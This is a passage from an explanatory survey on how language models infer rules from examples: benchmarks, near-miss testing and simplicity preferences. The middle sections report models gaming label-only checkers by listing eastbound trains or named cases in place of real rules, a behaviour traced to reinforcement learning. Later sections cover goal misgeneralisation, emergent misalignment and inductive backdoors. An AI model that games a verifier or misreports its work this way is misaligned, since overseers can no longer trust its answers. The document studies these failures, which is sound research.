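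Dual-Goal's effect also depended on the rule. Averaged over the six thinking settings, the prompt raised success from 14% to 72% on rules about sign, such as "all negative" or "mixed signs". On rules about properties such as being prime or a cube, success fell from 65% to 57%. A prompt that encourages tests outside the current rule should help more when the target rule is broad, and "all negative" accepts about an eighth of all possible sets, while very few sets consist entirely of cubes. But each model played only 15 games with sign rules, and the property rules also included some broad ones, such as "at least one multiple of 3".

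Like Wason, Jhaveri and colleagues divided the number of tests that broke the model's current rule by the number that fitted it. Settings with a higher ratio tended to be more successful, both among those with thinking and among those without. But turning on thinking raised success in all three Qwen3 models while lowering this ratio.

| Model | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Ratio without thinking | Ratio with thinking |
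|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Thinking must therefore have helped in some way other than encouraging negative tests. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of strategy, because a program checked only whether each set fitted the stated rule, not what the model intended. If a model tried to confirm "all prime" with 7, 9, 11, the program would count this as a negative test because 9 is not prime. Models without thinking may make more such mistakes.

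A further experiment suggests that much of the difficulty is in coming up with the right rule. The researchers gave three Qwen3 models, all with thinking on, a list of the possible rules and told them that each was equally likely. With only four tests, Qwen3-32B found the right rule in 77% of games, compared with 41% in the main experiment. With the list, Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-32B's ratio of negative to positive tests from 1.00 to 2.05 but its success rate by only two percentage points, though Qwen3-8B improved by nine points.

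Jhaveri and colleagues then tried to fine-tune models to test rules this way when given only the plain prompt. They trained the models on tests that a teacher model had chosen under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, and the rules used in training differed from those in the final evaluation.

| Model | Teacher | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | itself, with Think-in-Opposites | 21% | 35% |
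| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, plain prompt | 21% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with Think-in-Opposites | 21% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | itself, with Think-in-Opposites | 41% | 64% |

All the gains except the first were statistically significant. Learning from a larger model's ordinary tests accounted for 23 points of the smaller model's best gain, and the special prompt added another 15.

In two more experiments, the training sometimes carried over to other tasks, but there was no clear pattern to which model benefited on which task. One experiment used the Blicket test, in which a player places objects on a machine to find out which of them turn it on and by what rule. Qwen3-32B, trained on its own tests, improved from 57% to 77%, but the original model reached 86% when given a Think-in-Opposites prompt for this task. Qwen3-8B hardly changed. In the other experiment, models had up to five more attempts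 at competition mathematics problems they had got wrong. Qwen3-8B improved from 33% to 60% on one set of problems and from 30% to 40% on another, while Qwen3-32B's gains were not statistically significant.

### Choosing a case that separates the candidates

A learner does not know whether its rule is too broad or too narrow, so it cannot tell which kind of test it needs. It can instead compare several candidate rules and test a case on which they disagree. Banatt and colleagues used this idea to judge how informative models' tests were. They generated 2,000 possible rules and counted how many each test eliminated.

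In the founder example, the six "founded by" rules that fit the four original cases differ only in their constraints on x and y. If the six are equally likely and a share p of them accepts a case, the expected information from asking about that case is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is highest, at one bit, when half the candidates accept the case.

| Case | Rules that accept it | Rules that reject it | Expected information |
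|---|---|---|---|
| (Apple, Steve Jobs) | 6 | 0 | 0 bits |
| (Jamestown, Virginia Company) | 1 | 5 | 0.65 bits |
| (Saint Petersburg, Peter the Great) | 2 | 4 | 0.92 bits |
| (Red Cross, Henry Dunant) | 4 | 2 | 0.92 bits |
| (Visa, Bank of America) | 3 | 3 | 1 bit |

The Visa pair is a positive test of "x was founded by y" and a negative test of "company founded by a person". Either answer eliminates three of the six rules. If the learner then asks about the Red Cross and Saint Petersburg, only one rule will be left. A learner that chooses cases this way doesn't have to decide between positive and negative tests.

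Jhaveri and colleagues note that methods based on expected information need an explicit set of candidate rules with a probability for each. A model has to produce that set itself, and it may leave out the correct rule. If none of its candidates restricts y to people, they will all classify the Visa pair like any other company and its founder, so the calculation will give the model no reason to ask whether a founder can be a bank.

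## Rules that fit every example and fail on new cases

If a learner cannot ask about new cases, a perfect score on the examples is weak evidence that its rule is correct, because it wrote the rule to fit those examples. In 2026, researchers measured how weak this evidence is by testing models' rules on new cases and on the old cases under new names.

### Formulas for small worlds

A benchmark released in February 2026, and since updated with newer models, uses invented "worlds" of 5 to 12 objects each. An object may have property P, property Q, both or neither, and two relations, R and S, link some objects to others. The prompt lists these facts and the objects that fit a hidden rule, called the planted formula.

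The model has to write one formula that gives the right label to every object in every world. The formula may use "and", "or", "not", "there is an object such that" and "for every object", but it can't name individual objects, so the model can't just list the objects that fit. A program evaluates the formula on each object, so the score doesn't depend on how the formula is worded.

Many wrong formulas would fit a few random worlds, so the program that generates the problems searches for worlds that distinguish the planted formula from a set of decoys. Some decoys are the planted formula with a guard removed. A guard is a condition that limits which objects a clause covers, as "y is a person" limits which founders count in the founder example.

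Suppose P means "red", R means "points to", and the planted formula is "x points to a red object":

∃y (R(x, y) ∧ P(y))

The symbol ∃y means "there is an object y such that", and ∧ means "and". The guard is P(y). In world 1, a and c both point to b, which is red. In world 2, d points to e, and e points to f, which is red. In a third world, held out for testing, g and h point to each other and h is red. There are no other links or red objects. The table shows which objects each formula accepts, with wrong acceptances in bold. Length is the number of symbols, not counting brackets and commas.

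| Formula in words | Length | World 1 | World 2 | New world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x points to a red object (planted) | 8 | a, c | e | g |
| x points to something (guard dropped) | 5 | a, c | **d**, e | g, **h** |
| x is not red | 3 | a, c | **d**, e | g |
| x points to an object that points to nothing | 12 | a, c | e | none |

All four formulas fit world 1. In world 2, object d is a near miss for the guard, since it points to something that isn't red, and it rules out the two shorter formulas. The longest formula still fits because the red objects, b and f, both happen to point to nothing. It fails in the new world, where it wrongly rejects g.

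This is the full-observation task, in which the prompt gives every fact. It has 375 problems with four to ten worlds each.

The contrastive task has 200 problems, each with seven or eight YES worlds and two or three NO worlds. The labels come from the planted formula in the YES worlds and from a decoy in the NO worlds. To pass, a formula must match every label in the YES worlds and disagree with at least one label in each NO world. If world 2 were a NO world labelled by "x points to something", d and e would be labelled as fitting. The two shorter formulas would fail because they accept exactly those objects, but the longest would pass because it accepts only e.

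The completion task also has 200 problems, but the prompt leaves 20% of the facts about one or both relations unknown. A formula passes if the gaps in each world can be filled so that it matches the labels. If it were unknown whether d points to e, "x points to something" would pass too, because the gap could be filled with "no".

### Length and performance on new worlds

On the full-observation task, Grok 4 passed 50.7% of the problems, more than any other model. GPT-5.4 passed 96% of the simplest problems and 8% of the hardest.

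The benchmark's author then generated five new worlds for each problem, labelled them with the planted formula, and tested the formulas that had passed. A formula matched a new world only if it labelled every object correctly. The table separates formulas at most one symbol longer than the planted one from those longer than that.

| Model | Problems passed | New worlds matched, short formulas | New worlds matched, longer formulas |
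|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7% | 97.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7% | 88.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 92.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4% | 93.6% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.0% | 96.6% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 86.8% | 20.6% |

Across the ten models compared, the short formulas matched 77–98% of new worlds and the longer ones matched 7–73%. The 7% and 73% figures come from two models that wrote very few long formulas that passed, about six for one model and three for the other.

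GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did equally well on the worlds they were given. But nearly three-quarters of GPT-5.2's passing formulas were in the longer group, compared with about two-fifths of GPT-5.4's. If we weight the rates in the table by these shares, GPT-5.2's passing formulas matched roughly 36% of new worlds and GPT-5.4's roughly 64%.

Long formulas did worse than short ones even on the same problem, so the gap isn't only due to models writing long formulas for harder problems. The author compared passing formulas that different models had written for the same problem, excluding any identical to the planted one. On average, the shortest scored 36 percentage points higher than the longest. Where a problem had both a compact formula and a bloated one (more than 25 symbols over the planted length), the compact ones matched 86.9% of new worlds and the bloated ones 12.5%.

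In one problem, the planted formula had 15 symbols and required everything x links to by S to link by R to something with property Q. GPT-5.2's formula had 370 symbols because it branched on overall features of the worlds, such as whether they contain an object of a certain kind, and applied a different condition in each branch. It got every given label right, but it was close to a list of answers, even though it named no object.

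Length predicts success here partly because the benchmark's planted formulas all come from a library of fairly short templates, so a formula of 370 symbols is almost certain to be wrong. If some of the planted formulas had been long, the shortest fitting formula would have been wrong more often.

### When the examples leave many formulas standing

GPT-5.2 passed 82.5% of the problems on the contrastive task, nearly twice its share on the full-observation task. But on new YES worlds, its short passing formulas matched the labels only 7.2% of the time, and its longer ones 2.3%. The highest rate for any model was 16.7%, for DeepSeek V4 Pro's short formulas.

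The examples did not single out the planted formula, so the benchmark's author does not read this as a simple failure to reason. The generator is designed to choose YES worlds that several decoys also fit, then add NO worlds to eliminate those decoys. But a NO world eliminates only formulas that match its labels on every object. A formula that is wrong in some other way will usually disagree with at least one label and survive, so the version space stays large.

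In one problem, the planted formula had 18 symbols. GPT-5.2 answered "x has Q, or links to something by R", and Grok 4 answered "x has P, or links to something by R". Both formulas have eight symbols, and both passed. They disagree about any object that has Q but not P and has no outgoing R link, and nothing in the problem favoured either formula.

Matching a whole world is also hard, because a formula must label all seven to nine objects correctly. A formula that labelled each object correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the rest, would match a world of eight objects only about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). Formulas that get most labels right could therefore still produce the low figures.

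### Dropped guards in answers that passed

Some of the passing answers left out a guard, an omission similar to a missing type constraint. In one contrastive problem, the planted formula required x to link by R to an object that links by S to something with both P and Q. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the same formula without Q, and its answer passed because Q made no difference in any of the problem's worlds.

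In one completion problem, the planted formula was "x does not have P, and links by R to an object with P and without Q". Five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, dropped both conditions on the linked object and all answered "x does not have P, and links by R to something".

The task setup was partly responsible for the omission, since the examples in both problems allowed it and the prompt told the models to prefer simpler formulas.

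Other omissions did contradict the examples. Models often replaced a condition on every linked object with a condition on just one. In one completion problem, each object that x linked to had to meet a further condition, but DeepSeek V4 Pro answered that x links by R to some object with P. Its formula failed in all three worlds. Among three models' answers to completion problems whose planted formula contained "every", between 70% and 81% of those that failed or ran more than 25 symbols too long used only "there is".

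### Lists in place of rules

The formulas in that benchmark cannot name objects. When the format does allow names, a model can fit any set of labels by listing the positive examples. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found that some models do this.

They used SLR-Bench, a set of 1,000 problems about trains that *SLR* (2025) introduced. Each problem lists facts about which cars each train has and what they are like. Eastbound trains are the positive examples and westbound trains are the negative ones. The model writes its rule as a small logic program. A train counts as eastbound only if this follows from the rule and the facts. The rule solves the problem if it fits every example.

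In a simplified problem, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A model could answer "a train is eastbound if it has a red car" or "train0 is eastbound". A program that checks only the labels accepts both, although the second answer implies nothing about any other train. The model was asked for a minimal rule that captures the pattern in the trains' attributes, so listing the eastbound trains does not complete the task.

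To catch lists, Helff and colleagues check each answer twice. The first check uses the original problem. For the second, a program renames every train and car, in the facts as well as in the examples, but leaves words such as "red" unchanged:

| | Original problem | Renamed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | train0 has car0, which is red; train1 has car1, which is blue | t1 has c1, which is red; t2 has c2, which is blue |
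| Eastbound | train0 | t1 |
| "Eastbound if it has a red car" | accepts train0 | accepts t1 |
| "train0 is eastbound" | accepts train0 | accepts nothing |

The two problems have the same structure, so a rule about the cars gives the same result on both. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. The test needs only the model's answer, so it works on models whose internal reasoning is not public.

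Some shortcuts were plain lists. For one problem, GPT-5-mini stated separately that each train from train0 to train9 is eastbound. GPT-5 once wrote its list as a rule, in which a train is eastbound if it has any of several cars identified by name. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged models to conceal the shortcut. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a model could produce the same text just by following the usual format for a rule.

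The number of shortcuts rose with GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it reasons before answering.

| Effort | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts, out of 1,000 | Shortcuts as a share of problems without a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 68% | 32 | 10% |
| High | 80% | 84 | about 40% |

The paper's breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83 at high effort, not 84. More reasoning produced more real rules as well as more lists. About 70% of the lists at high effort came from the hardest quarter of the problems, which fits the explanation that the model gives a list when it can't find a rule.

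### Training against a checker

Helff and colleagues trace the lists to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a program checks a model's answers, and the model learns to produce more answers like those that passed. If the program checks only the labels, a list gets the same reward as a rule. The researchers found no shortcuts in the answers of any model trained without this method, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three sizes of Ministral 3. Those models failed on nearly all of the hardest problems, so they had many opportunities to give a list instead of a rule.

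However, the paper has to presume which training method OpenAI used for its models. The method alone is also not enough to produce lists. Two OLMo 3 models, whose training is public, were trained with it and produced none, while OLMo 3.1, which had more of this training, produced 13.

The same group's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* covers many more models and suggests that the pattern is less general. It has 56 entries, some of them the same model at different effort levels, and 30 show no shortcuts. Gemini 3 Flash solved 81% of the problems with real rules and never gave a list. The seven entries with more than 30 shortcuts are all OpenAI models, led by GPT-5 Nano with 368 at medium effort. The newer GPT-5.4 Mini, also from OpenAI, has none.

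More effort doesn't always produce more lists either. GPT-5 Nano produced 70 lists at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B produced 4, 57 and 11 at the same levels.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on the train problems for about 500 steps. The two runs differed only in the checker that decided the reward. One checker used the problems with their original names, and the other used the renamed versions. In both runs, the researchers recorded the reward that each checker would have given the answers, up to a maximum of 10.

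With the ordinary checker, the scores on the original and renamed problems rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original problems kept rising while the score on the renamed ones levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero throughout. A checker that looks only at labels can therefore teach a model to write lists, and renaming removes the incentive to do so.

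The experiment used one run of each kind on a small model, and every result in the paper comes from the train problems. Helff and colleagues leave open whether larger models would learn lists the same way and whether models take similar shortcuts in other kinds of reasoning.

The renaming test is also limited to catching rules that depend on names, including those patched with named exceptions, such as "y has led x, except Nadella and Mulally". A wrong rule that doesn't depend on names would pass. For example, "x was founded by y" would pass because it gives the same labels whatever the companies are called, and so would GPT-5.2's formula of 370 symbols. Only new cases that these rules label incorrectly can expose them.

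### Shortness as a guide

Lists and heavily patched formulas are usually long, which suggests choosing the shortest rule that fits. Programs that learn logical rules commonly do so. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), a survey of such programs, follows the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in distinguishing two arguments for preferring simpler rules. One is that if two rules do equally well on new cases, the simpler is better because simplicity is desirable in itself. The other is that if two rules do equally well on the examples, the simpler is likely to do better on new cases. Most of the programs rely on the second argument, whose prediction can be wrong.

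The method in *Efficient rule induction by ignoring pointless rules* (2025) is typical. It chooses the rule with the fewest errors on the examples and breaks ties in favour of the one with the fewest literals, which are single statements such as "x is an organisation". Under the founder rule, (x, y) fits if x was founded by y, x is an organisation and y is a person. This rule has four literals, counting its conclusion, or two without the type constraints. A list has one literal for each pair in it.

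The table compares these three answers as the examples accumulate. The last row adds (Red Cross, Henry Dunant) and two other pairs that fit.

| Examples | "x was founded by y" | List of the positive pairs | Target rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four original cases | 2 literals, no errors | 2 literals, no errors | 4 literals, no errors |
| Plus Saint Petersburg and Visa as negatives | 2 literals, 2 errors | 2 literals, no errors | 4 literals, no errors |
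| Plus three more positives | 2 literals, 2 errors | 5 literals, no errors | 4 literals, no errors |

With the four original cases, the target rule is the longest of the three, so it is not selected. The two near misses eliminate the broad rule, but the list is still shorter than the target rule because there are only two pairs to list. The target rule is selected only in the last row. A preference for short rules works against a list only when there are more positive examples than literals in the real rule. It also works against including a real condition until some example requires that condition.

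Shorter rules gain a further advantage if some of the labels may be wrong. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) argues for penalising length in that setting because a large rule can fit every training example and reject everything else. Its scoring method penalises one extra literal as much as one misclassified example, so "x was founded by y" in the last row has a penalty of four, two for its literals and two for its errors. The target rule also has a penalty of four. One near miss for each type constraint is therefore no longer enough, and breaking the tie would require a second example of either kind, such as another city with its human founder.

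The results on small worlds fit this account. Short formulas nearly always worked on new worlds in the full-observation task, where the generator had removed many of the short decoys. In the contrastive task, where many short formulas still fitted the examples, shorter formulas did only slightly better than longer ones. Among formulas for the same problem, the shortest matched 6.2% of new YES worlds and the longest matched 3.0%.

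A user choosing between a model's candidate rules can treat unusual length as a warning, particularly when a rule names individual cases or has a separate clause for each group of them. A short rule may lack a condition, which a user can detect by testing the rule on a near miss, a case that closely resembles the positive examples but should be labelled negative.

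## The same problem when the examples are training data

A checker that looks only at labels can reward a list during training, but a model can also learn a wrong rule when every reward is correct, because training cases, like the cases in a prompt, may fit more than one rule. Training changes the model's weights and usually produces no written rule to check.

### The coin experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent, a program that chooses actions, trained by reinforcement learning to play a video game called CoinRun. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

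When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles to the right-hand end of the level and generally ignored the coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, since the coin sometimes lay in its path. The agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

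This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it for any learning system. In a new setting, the system still has the abilities it needs for the intended task, but its behaviour fits a different goal that also did well in training. An agent that gets stuck or acts at random does not count. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the system need not represent a goal internally.

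In the coin experiment, "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, just as the six "founded by" rules give the same labels to the four original founder cases. The error therefore arises mainly because the examples fit more than one rule, and the learner's preference decides which rule it learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one, for instance because it depends on simpler features.

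They also measured such a preference directly by training an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then testing it in a maze with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour and not the shape. Si and colleagues used the same method on prompts, testing GPT-3 on cases where sentiment and subject gave opposite labels.

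### Adding cases that separate the goals

When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent became much better at going to the coin, and more such levels helped further. This is striking because an agent that always went right would have lost very little reward. If it hit the coin by accident in about 55% of the altered levels, it would have missed the coin in only 0.9% of all training levels.

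A single altered level can refute "go right" as a strict rule, but it may not stop an agent from following that rule, because reinforcement learning adjusts the weights a little at a time. The number of cases that separate the goals therefore matters, and so does how far apart they put them. In another maze, an agent trained with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random points in a region around the corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

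The failure in an experiment by Shah and colleagues is closer to a missing type constraint. An agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no points. The best policy was to collect shields while monsters were present and apples otherwise. One agent trained only on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, so the condition "while monsters are present" made little difference during training. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem.

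Here the training data did contain some of the missing information, because the agent earned rewards for apples and never for shields. The failure therefore also involves the third source of error, not using information that the examples provide. But the agent had not dropped the condition entirely, since it collected more shields than an agent trained on long games but fewer than if it had always preferred them.

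Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in a prompt. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables and then worked out an expression such as x + y − 3. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples fitted the rule "ask at least one question first" as well as the rule "ask for whatever is unknown". Gopher made this mistake even though the prompt also told it to give the value once all variables were known.

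### Rules that models can state after training

Unlike a game-playing agent, a language model can sometimes describe what it has learned. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places whose names were replaced with codes such as "City 50337". One of the five was Paris. No single distance identified a place, and each distance was to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. The training data included no questions about what the places were.

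After training on about 5,000 examples per place, ten models were asked which city each code name stood for. They answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without seeing any distances in the prompt or writing out their reasoning. In a separate task, models trained on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions could write a correct definition for most of the simpler ones, such as x + 14, but struggled with the more complex ones. The study also reproduced its results on a third task with Llama 3, an open model.

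These results contrast with those of Sherburn and colleagues, whose fine-tuned GPT-3 labelled strings correctly but misstated its rule every time. Both the models and the tasks differed, so the contrast does not show which difference matters. A city such as Paris may also be easier to identify than a condition on the last word of a string, because it has a name and many associations from earlier training.

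In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran versions of the city and function tasks on released copies of OLMo 3 saved at many points during its initial training. After fine-tuning, the ability to name the hidden city or function came and went from one copy to another. So the same examples can teach a model a rule that it can state or one that it can't, depending on its weights when fine-tuning begins.

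The choice among rules that fit the examples in a prompt varied in the same way. In one test, the prompt contained 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, followed by the question 68 − 60. Both "do the arithmetic" and "add one to the last answer" fit the examples, but the first gives 8 and the second gives 4. The larger OLMo 3 model scored 81% on such questions after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests stayed stable, so a model's preference among fitting rules can change abruptly while its general ability hardly changes.

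### Behaviour broader than the training data

In the coin experiment, the training cases covered the whole game but not every position of the coin. In other experiments, the cases cover one narrow subject, but the model's behaviour changes far beyond it. Betley and colleagues trained models on several such datasets in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). Training on outdated bird names led a model to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century, as Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues recount in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026).

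*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduced another case with Qwen3-14B. Its training answers were only city names, such as "Danzig", but the model began to volunteer German nationalism and Nazi-era history. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found a similar effect with 200 dry economics questions. The trained model expressed left-wing or right-wing views on unrelated subjects, depending on which way the answers leaned.

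At least two rules fit the bird data: "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone from the nineteenth century would". Fine-tuning often trains a model to predict only the answers, not the questions, as in *Connecting the Dots*. Both rules then predict the training answers equally well, so the size principle doesn't favour the first rule, even though every example is about birds. The lack of questions on other subjects is no evidence against the broader rule, just as pairs picked without regard to the target rule gave no evidence for a type constraint. If this explanation is right, the model's prior determines how far the behaviour spreads, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

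People find these effects hard to foresee. Ye and colleagues built an automated search for training datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and collected 6,575 of them. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of 64 datasets correctly predicted which behaviour each would cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model reached 86%. The search favoured datasets with effects that were hard to predict, so these figures do not measure how often ordinary data has such effects.

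Such effects occur in ordinary development. Ye and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model less honest. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied models including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and traced unintended behaviour in open models to particular parts of their training data. One example was rejecting true facts when a question came in a certain format. Developers assemble training data from separate collections, and the examples within a collection can share accidental features, like the founder examples copied from a company register.

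*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared training data in which accidental features were correlated with the right answer at levels of 10% and 90%. The models often did worse at the higher level, but not always, and no training method was best in every case.

### Why the broader rule wins

Much of the research on this question concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that the model learns a character. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on a character's answers in one field showed that character's traits in others, including health and car maintenance. Flattery and confident invention carried over more strongly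 than malice. But the training data was designed to express those characters, so the result does not show that a model infers a character from data about something else.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before training, they measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the model's internal activity. After training, the closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from each network's best layer. Both choices make the relationship look stronger than it would for single prompts. Still, the pattern counts against the idea that the model switches completely to a new character, because that should affect distant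 prompts too. Models prompted to be evil did not show this pattern.

The format of the data also mattered. Rewriting the same content from advice into code, or the reverse, cut broad misalignment by about half on average. The original explanation in terms of two fixed rules is therefore too simple. What the model learns can extend to similar cases and weaken as they become less similar, without a fixed boundary.

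Distance predicts where the behaviour spreads, but it doesn't explain why training fails to confine it to the original subject. Soligo and colleagues (2026), whose work Li and colleagues summarise, argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to one task. To limit the behaviour, the model must learn an extra condition, and the training data may contain no cases that require it. Omitting that condition would be the training counterpart of leaving out a redundant type constraint.

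The effect of training also depends on the model, so the examples alone cannot explain it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent broad misalignment in models with over 200 billion parameters but not in models with under 70 billion. When Wen and colleagues trained different saved copies of OLMo 3 on the same insecure code, some became more misaligned and others slightly safer.

General theories of neural networks offer limited help. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, these networks work well on new cases even when the conditions that classical learning theory requires are not met. Recent explanations rely on a preference for simpler models among the many that fit the data. However, a rule that is simple for a network to learn need not be short in English, and "go right" and "reach the coin" are equally short, so their length does not show which one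 a network would learn.

### Comparing prompts with training

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They strengthened 24 traits, such as cooperation and power-seeking, one at a time, either with eight examples in a prompt or by fine-tuning on 50, and measured how much the other traits changed. If prompts and training favour the same broader rules, these changes should match across the two methods.

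| What they used to predict the side effects of fine-tuning | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning other models on the same trait | 0.71 |
| Examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B before instruction training | 0.67 |
| A written instruction in the prompt | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B after instruction training | 0.16 |

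Prompts were a good guide for the base model, which only continues text, but a poor one for the version trained to follow instructions. Hunter and colleagues compared one pair of models and ran each combination once. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning also had different side effects, so no single set of preferences applies to all training.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on invented grammars, using 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. The models saw only valid strings, either in a prompt or in training. The researchers then checked whether the models gave new valid strings a higher probability than near misses, which had a single error. Fine-tuning usually did better on the original grammar. On altered grammars, the two methods performed about equally, and both did well only when the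 change was small. With few examples, the same strings tended to be difficult for prompted and fine-tuned models, but this agreement weakened as the models learned the grammar better.

Other comparisons have produced conflicting results. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that a model can generalise more flexibly from a prompt than from fine-tuning on the same information. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 could not identify the hidden cities from up to 200 examples in a prompt. However, Treutlein and colleagues chose their tasks to show what training could do, gave the prompted model far fewer examples than the fine-tuned one, and didn't let it write out its reasoning.

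How a prompt presents its examples also affects what a model infers from them. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that harmful answers in a prompt led some models to misbehave broadly when the prompt presented the answers as behaviour to continue, but not when it presented them as evidence to consult. Hunter and colleagues describe a similar effect in training. In two studies from 2025, bad behaviour spread less when the training prompts explicitly asked for it. The request gives the model another explanation for the answers, much as a user can explain in a prompt how they chose the examples.

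### What a learner in training cannot do

In a conversation, a model can check with the user whether (Visa, Bank of America) fits the rule. In ordinary fine-tuning, the developer chooses every case, and the model cannot request one. A reinforcement learner influences the cases it sees, but it acts to gain reward, not to find out which goal is correct. In another game by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. It learned to chop ever faster and wiped out nearly all the trees. Only after a long period with almost no reward did it learn to spare some.

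Researchers also have to work out from behaviour what a trained system has learned, and the answer may be ambiguous. The coin agent could have learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went through it in all 114 cases, so "go right" was the better description. But a second part of the system, which estimated future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

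The table separates claims about prompts that these experiments have tested in training from those that are only analogies.

| Claim about prompts | Status in training |
|---|---|
| A wrong rule can fit every example and fail on new cases | Tested in games |
| Cases that separate the rules reduce the error | Tested in games, where the effect was gradual |
| Learners prefer some fitting rules to others | Tested in games and language models |
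| Models can misstate a rule they apply correctly | Tested in fine-tuned language models, with mixed results |
| One near miss per condition is enough | Analogy only |
| More positive examples favour the narrower rule | Analogy only |
| Models tend to leave out type constraints | Analogy only |

A researcher could use the founder example to test the last three by fine-tuning copies of a model on labelled pairs from a company register. The training data for one copy would include no near misses, and the data for the others would include increasing numbers of cities and corporate founders. The labels each copy then gave to new cities, banks and charities would show which conditions it had learned. Giving the same pairs to the original model in a prompt would show whether it needs fewer near misses in a prompt than in training.
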